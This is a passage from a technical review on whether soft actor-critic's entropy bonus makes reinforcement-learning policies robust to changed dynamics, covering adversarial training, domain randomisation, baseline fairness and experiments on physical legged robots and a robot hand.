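Part of the gap may also come from how $\delta$ was chosen. For the pendulum, the paper tries ten values and keeps the one with the best overall robustness. If all ten were equally good and each test score had random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of the ten would on average look 31 points better than a single setting. SAC's target entropy might also affect robustness, but the paper describes no similar search over it. On several tasks, the paper also gives RFQI, an earlier robust method, the same numerical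 budget as DR-SAC, although RFQI measures changes in dynamics by a different distance.

Offline learning adds another possible explanation. An offline agent tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in its data, and it can't try them to correct its estimates. A pessimistic critic could reduce this error and improve the policy even if the environment didn't change.

### An adversary that shifts the next state

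In a 2021 workshop paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues avoided the problem with exact simulators by changing the next state directly. Their adversary, a linear function of the state and action, adds a small displacement to the next state before the critic evaluates it, and is trained to lower the value. The displacement has a length of at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, in states rescaled to a variance of about 1.

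Stanton and colleagues trained ten agents of each type for 3 million steps, then multiplied the body's mass or its friction with the ground by a constant. Some changes were extreme, such as giving an Ant (a four-legged body) about 16 times its normal mass. Plain SAC was brittle. On the Hopper, agents that earned high returns in training did not keep them when the floor had less friction. The adversarial version did well over a wider range of masses and frictions on the Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with little loss on the original task. It brought no such benefit on HalfCheetah or a simulated humanoid. The paper reports returns only as curves, so it gives no number for how much SAC's return fell.

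The comparison is fairer than most because all the agents received the same amount of computation for tuning, and each had to use a single set of settings for every task. The paper also suggests choosing the adversary's limit by raising it until the return on the original task starts to drop. A designer can do this without knowing what will change at deployment.

A control experiment replaced the adversary's displacements with random noise. The adversary gave more consistent gains across tasks than the noise did, so practice with small random disturbances does not explain all of its benefit. But the noise affects the states, not the motor commands, so the control does not test the argument that SAC becomes robust by training with noisy actions.

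Every agent used a fixed temperature of 0.2, but the printed formula for the adversarial critic leaves out the entropy of the next action, which standard SAC includes. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the adversarial agent resembles SACLite (SAC without future entropy) with an adversary added. It would then differ from standard SAC in both the adversary and the entropy bonus.

### Changes in the middle of an episode

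In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for how much performance SAC loses when the dynamics change. They trained a SAC policy to walk in simulation and froze it. After 500 steps of a 5,000-step episode, they changed the motors, mass or friction and left the change in place. They ran 30 trials per condition.

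Their own method keeps the policy frozen and adds small corrections, learned during the episode, to its commands. It limits the size of the corrections and weakens those that oppose the policy's command. They compared it with several other methods, including RARL, in which an adversary learns to push the robot during training, and RMA and PEARL, which are designed to infer hidden conditions from recent experience.

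The next table gives results for the Go1, a four-legged robot. The last three columns show each agent's reward after the change as a share of its reward before the change. The reward per step before the change is estimated from the published totals and averages.

| Method | Reward per step before the change | Motors at 76% strength | Mass up 15% | Friction 2.1 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
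| Frozen SAC | 3.7 | 43% | 100% | 93% |
| Frozen SAC with corrections | 3.9 | 67% | 104% | 97% |
| SAC with domain randomisation | 3.1 | 38% | 90% | 29% |
| RARL | 2.1 | 108% | 47% | 65% |
| RMA | 4.5 | 64% | 97% | 89% |
| PEARL | 4.0 | 91% | 96% | 87% |

Plain SAC lost none of its reward with a heavier body and little with more friction, but it lost more than half with weak motors. On two other simulated robots, the two-legged Cassie and the humanoid H1, it earned 96% to 106% of its original reward when mass rose by 15% or friction by 30% to 40%. These results do not show that the entropy bonus makes SAC tolerate changes in mass and friction, because a policy trained without it might walk just as well with a slightly heavier body.

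With weak motors, RARL earned 108% of its normal reward, the highest percentage in that column, but its normal reward was only a little over half of SAC's. It earned about 2.2 per step with weak motors, compared with 3.6 for PEARL. Domain randomisation's normal reward was about a sixth lower than SAC's, and it still did worse than plain SAC after all three changes. RMA and PEARL had higher normal rewards than SAC, so robust training does not always reduce normal reward.

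In *RobustRLlib*, by contrast, SAC with domain randomisation was the best online method under changed dynamics. The two studies differ in their tasks, training variations and implementations, any of which could explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, knowing which method was used does not reliably predict how it will compare with SAC.

The headline result for the new method is faster recovery. Jayasinghe and colleagues measured how many steps each agent needed to regain half of the reward it lost when the dynamics changed. With the heavier Go1, the corrections cut this from 1,950 steps to 168, a reduction of 91% (the abstract gives 87% as the largest reduction on this robot). But the frozen SAC policy's average reward was the same before and after that change, so the loss must have been small. The gain with weak motors, from 43% to 67%, matters more in practice, and it comes from adapting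 during deployment rather than from a more robust fixed policy.

### Planning around a trained policy

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also improved a trained policy without retraining it. Their baseline is MBPO, which learns a model of the dynamics and uses the model's predictions as extra training data. The original version of MBPO trains its policy with SAC.

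At each step of deployment, the method starts from the trained policy's action and searches for a better one by simulating several steps ahead with the learned model. An adversary moves every predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers its value. The simulation stops when the predictions of several copies of the model diverge, because the search could otherwise exploit the model's errors. Without this safeguard, the method did worse than the unmodified policy in a test on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that must touch a target.

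The tests changed the Hopper's torso mass and friction, and the damping and gear ratio of the Reacher's joints. Herremans and colleagues trained each algorithm five times. Planning against the adversary reduced the loss of return in every test, including those with two changes at once. The paper plots the returns but doesn't list them, so the baseline's loss and the difference between the algorithms can't be stated exactly.

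Their experiment includes a planner without an adversary, which separates the effects of the two. On the Reacher, planning alone made the agent substantially more robust. On the Hopper, most of the benefit came from the adversary. If they had compared only the full method with MBPO, they could have credited the adversary with gains that any planner would have produced. The adversary's strength also mattered on the Hopper, where returns were stable for displacement limits from 0.045 to 0.075 and got worse at 0.12.

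### How fair the baseline is

A researcher who proposes a new method has a reason to keep adjusting it until it works, and less reason to do the same for SAC. Even in a neutral benchmark, settings can differ between agents. On FetchReach, where a robot hand must reach a target, Chen and colleagues gave SAC with domain randomisation a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.95, but plain SAC a learning rate of 0.0003 and a discount factor of 0.99. The two agents therefore differ in more than domain randomisation on that task. These settings match on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

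The methods also trained for different lengths of time. In the same benchmark, SAC trained for 1 million steps, PPO for 2 million, and ATLA-SA, the best method against noisy observations and altered actions, for about 5 million. More steps do not always mean more computation, since 2 million steps of PPO took half as long as 1 million of SAC on Walker2d. But an agent with more experience may simply be better at the task.

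Bias can also favour SAC. Eysenbach and Levine, who set out to show that MaxEnt RL is robust, found SAC at least competitive with adversarial methods built on DDPG, an older algorithm. Researchers promoting a robust version of SAC usually find that it outperforms plain SAC. Both findings can be true, since SAC may outperform adversarially trained DDPG and still improve with adversarial training.

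Each study also tests SAC with only one setting of the entropy bonus, chosen for learning the original task and not for robustness. Stanton and colleagues fixed the temperature, while Chen and colleagues and Cui and colleagues let SAC adjust it automatically to meet a default entropy target. Massiani and colleagues found that higher temperatures mostly helped the Hopper withstand disturbances, so a default SAC agent may be less robust than the best MaxEnt agent.

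### The missing control

When a method built for robustness beats SAC, the result shows that SAC leaves room for improvement, but entropy may still contribute to SAC's robustness. Measuring that contribution requires a low-entropy control (the same algorithm at or near zero temperature).

The following table shows made-up scores after a change in dynamics. In all three cases, the robust version of SAC scores 80 and plain SAC scores 60.

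| Case | SAC, temperature zero | SAC | Robust SAC, temperature zero | Robust SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy has no effect | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Entropy helps, but only without the robust method | 30 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Entropy helps with or without it | 30 | 60 | 50 | 80 |

The comparisons with SAC in these papers fill only the "SAC" and "Robust SAC" columns, so they can't distinguish between the cases. In the second case, a designer who adopts the robust method could drop the entropy bonus and avoid the trouble it causes in tasks that need precise actions. In the third, dropping it would lower the score by 30 points.

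Chen and colleagues ran PPO without an entropy bonus, but its results cannot replace the missing columns because PPO differs from SAC in many other ways. A zero-temperature control must also learn the original task about as well as SAC does, which the least random agent in Polovina's driving tests did not do.

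## Evidence from physical robots

A walking robot helped popularize the claim that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes policies robust to changes in dynamics. In 2018, it learned to walk on a flat floor with soft actor-critic (SAC), then crossed slopes, steps and wooden blocks. Its developers report no test of a less random policy on the same obstacles, so the demonstration can't show that entropy was the reason it succeeded. The humanoid robots of 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on simulators that vary the physics during training, and one of the algorithms that works on them has no entropy bonus.

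### A walking robot trained on flat ground

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg, without a simulator. The robot earned reward for the distance it covered and lost some for jerky movements, for rolling to one side and for folding its front legs under its body. It learned to walk in about two hours, over 160,000 control steps and roughly 400 attempts of at most ten seconds each.

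The researchers then sent the robot up and down a slope, through a pile of wooden blocks and down some steps. They repeated the tests ten times, and the robot succeeded every time. They also pushed it backwards for about a second or sideways for about half a second, and it returned to its regular gait in all ten tests. The paper doesn't define success on the obstacles, but presumably the robot had to cross them without falling. After ten successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 69% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). The paper also doesn't state whether the robot sampled its actions in these tests or used the mean action.

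A demonstration like this can show that a trained policy tolerated a particular change, but not why, because it includes no low-entropy policy for comparison. The paper compares the learned gait with that of the manufacturer's controller, but reports no obstacle tests for that controller. If it could also cross the blocks and steps, the obstacles may have been easy for this robot.

Other features of the robot could also explain its success. The researchers set the motors to respond gently for safety, and legs that give way under load absorb some of the shock from a bump. The learned gait also had a wide stance and a low body, which make a robot harder to tip over. The robot may have learned this stance because its own random movements during training kept throwing it off balance, in which case the training noise partly explains its success. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute the robustness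 of MaxEnt policies to the "injection of structured noise during training".

The researchers made one comparison, on a simulated Minitaur. The SAC policy recovered from sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons that lasted half a second, while the best of 1,000 policies trained with PPO recovered from only up to 130 newtons. Neither algorithm's training included pushes. The researchers only "suspect" that entropy maximisation is the cause, and this caution is justified because SAC and PPO differ in many other ways. Comparing SAC policies trained at different fixed temperatures would have been a better test. The researchers had already trained such policies in simulation to find the best temperature, but they report no push tests for them.

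### A robot hand

Haarnoja and colleagues describe the other well-known demonstration in the second SAC paper. A three-fingered hand with nine motors had to turn a valve until its coloured part faced right, using only camera images to see where the valve was. Training took 300,000 steps, or about 20 hours including resets. When the researchers gave the policy the valve's position directly, training took 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with another algorithm. (The paper names that algorithm as PPO, whereas Haarnoja and Levine call it natural policy gradients.)

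These figures measure how quickly the hand learned, not how well it handled changed dynamics. The valve started each attempt in a random position, but it also did so in training. The project page by Haarnoja and colleagues also shows a robustness test with visual perturbations, which change the camera images but not the dynamics.

The experiment with the robotic hand is better evidence that SAC is practical to train than that its policies are robust. Haarnoja and Levine suggest that training for maximum entropy can make an algorithm less sensitive to its settings and reduce the amount of data it needs. This is valuable on a physical robot, where every failed training run wastes hours and may break something, even if the final policy is no more robust than any other.

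### Varying the physics in training

Most recent robots learn in a simulator first. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so designers usually add domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, or during it, the simulator draws new values for physical parameters such as friction and mass. If $\xi$ stands for these parameters and $\mathcal D$ for the distribution the designer chose, the agent looks for

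$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal D}\big[G(\pi;p_\xi,r)\big].$$

An agent trained with domain randomisation learns what the same command does on a slippery floor and on a rough one, whereas an agent trained with an entropy bonus alone tries many commands on the same floor.

The two kinds of variation also differ in how long they last. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026) uses SAC to correct the movements of a camera-guided arm with six joints. In simulation, each part of the arm is slightly out of place for the whole episode, with typical errors of 0.5 mm in position and 3° in orientation. The randomness in SAC's actions changes at every step, and if the noise is independent, its average over 100 steps is a tenth as large as the noise in one step. An agent trained only with such noise has little experience of an error that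 stays in the same direction.

The linear example with the puck and the target line shows how this difference can affect a policy. In that example, an entropy bonus never changes the mean push, which stays at $-0.62x$. Suppose a designer instead trains the controller on two equally likely versions of the task, one with normal motors and one with motors 2.5 times as strong. The best controller that pushes in proportion to the distance then pushes by $-0.44x$. The table gives the average cost per step.

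| Environment | Ordinary, or MaxEnt mean action ($-0.62x$) | Trained on both motor strengths ($-0.44x$) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal motors | 1.62 | 1.74 |
| Motors 2.5 times as strong | 1.97 | 1.21 |
| Normal motors, constant extra push of 1 | 5.24 | 7.90 |

Domain randomisation makes the controller much better with strong motors, slightly worse with normal ones, and considerably worse against a constant push, which the designer left out of training. So domain randomisation protects against changes the designer thought of, but can weaken the controller against others.

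### Humanoids with and without an entropy bonus

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) adapted TD3, which has no entropy bonus, to learn from many simulations at once. They then ran the trained policy on a Booster T1 humanoid robot with its arms and waist fixed. To their knowledge, this was the first documented success on a full-size humanoid for an off-policy algorithm, one that reuses old data as SAC does. They also built a matching version of SAC, FastSAC, but its training tended to be unstable. They suspected that maximising entropy is difficult when a robot has many motors.

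Later that year, many of the same researchers made FastSAC work. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids to walk in that time on one graphics card. Part of the solution was to limit randomness by starting the temperature at 0.001 and capping the spread of the actions, because a high starting temperature combined with a loose cap sometimes caused too much exploration. They kept the entropy bonus, and found that adjusting the temperature automatically worked consistently better than fixing it. For walking, they set the target entropy at zero. If motor commands range from −1 to 1, a uniform distribution with that entropy covers half of each motor's range, compared with 18% at SAC's usual target.

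This paper's comparison of FastSAC and FastTD3 is the most informative for the claim, because both algorithms learned under the same domain randomisation. The simulator varied friction, motor response and the robot's mass, delayed commands, and pushed the robot every 5 to 10 seconds. In a harder version, the pushes came every 1 to 3 seconds. Both algorithms learned to walk under these conditions within 15 minutes. FastSAC did slightly better than FastTD3 in several walking tasks and better at imitating a long dance.

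The difference is small, and Seo and colleagues suggest that FastSAC explores more efficiently. If so, entropy helped the agent find a good policy, which is different from making a finished policy robust to unexpected disturbances. The experiment can't separate these two effects because it measures reward during training, while both agents are learning to withstand the pushes. A direct test would train both agents without pushes until they walk equally well, then push them.

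FastTD3 explored with very little noise (a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.05), yet the robot learned to keep its balance when the simulator pushed it every few seconds. An agent can therefore learn to withstand pushes without an entropy bonus or much action noise, if it is pushed during training.

On a real Unitree G1, another humanoid, FastSAC policies completed several motions, including a dance lasting more than two minutes. Seo and colleagues trained these policies with pushes and randomised friction, mass and motor response, and found that this made the robot's behaviour more stable at deployment. They report no FastTD3 results for the same motions on this robot, and they don't state whether the robot sampled its actions or used the mean action.

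A fair comparison on hardware would also need a suitable reward for each algorithm. In their earlier paper, Seo and colleagues found that a reward designed for PPO led FastTD3 to learn a gait with abrupt arm movements, which they considered unfit for a real robot. After they added stronger penalties, FastTD3 learned a smoother gait, but PPO trained on the new reward walked too slowly. If two algorithms trained on the same reward perform differently on a robot, the reason may be that the reward suits one of them better.

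### Random thumbs and steady legs

The method in *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang et al., 2026) shows why a policy's total entropy can be a poor guide to its robustness. The agent learns how to divide its randomness among the joints. In a simulated basketball task, it gave some of the most randomness to the left thumb, which had no role in the throw. When the ball hit the robot, the legs, torso and right arm moved almost deterministically.

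Keeping the legs steady while moving the thumb randomly is a sensible way for an agent to keep control and still collect the entropy bonus, but it gives the agent little practice at recovering from a stumble. Whether training noise teaches recovery therefore depends on which motors are noisy, and two policies with the same total entropy could have had very different practice.

Xue and colleagues also ran their method on a Unitree G1, which walked under joystick control and withstood moderate pushes without further training. The main text does not give the force of the pushes or the number of trials. The method uses the same procedure as FastSAC for moving from simulation to the robot, so domain randomisation is again a likely reason for the robustness. They compared their method with FastTD3 only in simulation, and the two methods also differ in their critics.

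The next table summarises the policies that reached a physical robot.

| Method | Robot | Target entropy | Training | Reported on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (Haarnoja and colleagues) | Minitaur | −1 nat per motor in the simulated version | Real robot on a flat floor | All ten repeats of the obstacle and push tests succeeded |
| FastTD3 (Seo and colleagues) | Booster T1 | No entropy bonus | Simulation | Successful transfer |
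| FastSAC (Seo and colleagues) | Unitree G1 | −0.5 nats per motor for imitating motions | Simulation with varied physics and pushes | Completed several motions, including a long dance |
| FastDSAC (Xue and colleagues) | Unitree G1 | 0 | Simulation, with FastSAC's transfer procedure | Walked and withstood moderate pushes |
| SAC as a correction (*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer*) | Six-jointed arm | −1 nat per joint | Simulation with misplaced arm parts | Transfer without further training |

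No two rows differ only in entropy. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) varies the training conditions more systematically, comparing SAC, PPO and a planning algorithm under four ranges of domain randomisation. However, it transfers policies from one simulator to another, not to a robot. It also reports transfer only for the best training run, so a single lucky run could decide the ranking.

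### Robots that keep learning

Some researchers now choose SAC because a robot can continue training with it after leaving the simulator. PPO discards its data after each update, which is acceptable in simulation but wasteful on hardware. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) trains SAC in simulation and then continues training on a race car, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, with three random seeds per experiment. The paper uses SAC because of its competitive results and its tolerance of different settings, and also reports experiments with TD3.

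In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) have the same goal but have so far worked only in simulation. They modified SAC until it matched PPO's reward on seven simulated legged robots. Among other changes, they started training with actions that were much less random and close to the robot's normal posture, which made learning faster and more stable. They write that exploration driven by entropy is "not uniformly beneficial across tasks". Their results also varied more between random seeds than PPO's, although consistency across seeds was one of the advantages originally claimed for SAC.

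*The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a legged robot built for research, reports that SAC learned poorly on the robot with the original reward scale but consistently across seeds with larger rewards. At a fixed temperature, larger rewards reduce the relative weight of the entropy bonus, so the robot probably learned better with less weight on entropy.

Success after further learning is weak evidence that the original policy was robust, as with other methods that adapt during deployment. Reusing old data also does not require an entropy bonus, since TD3 can do it without one.
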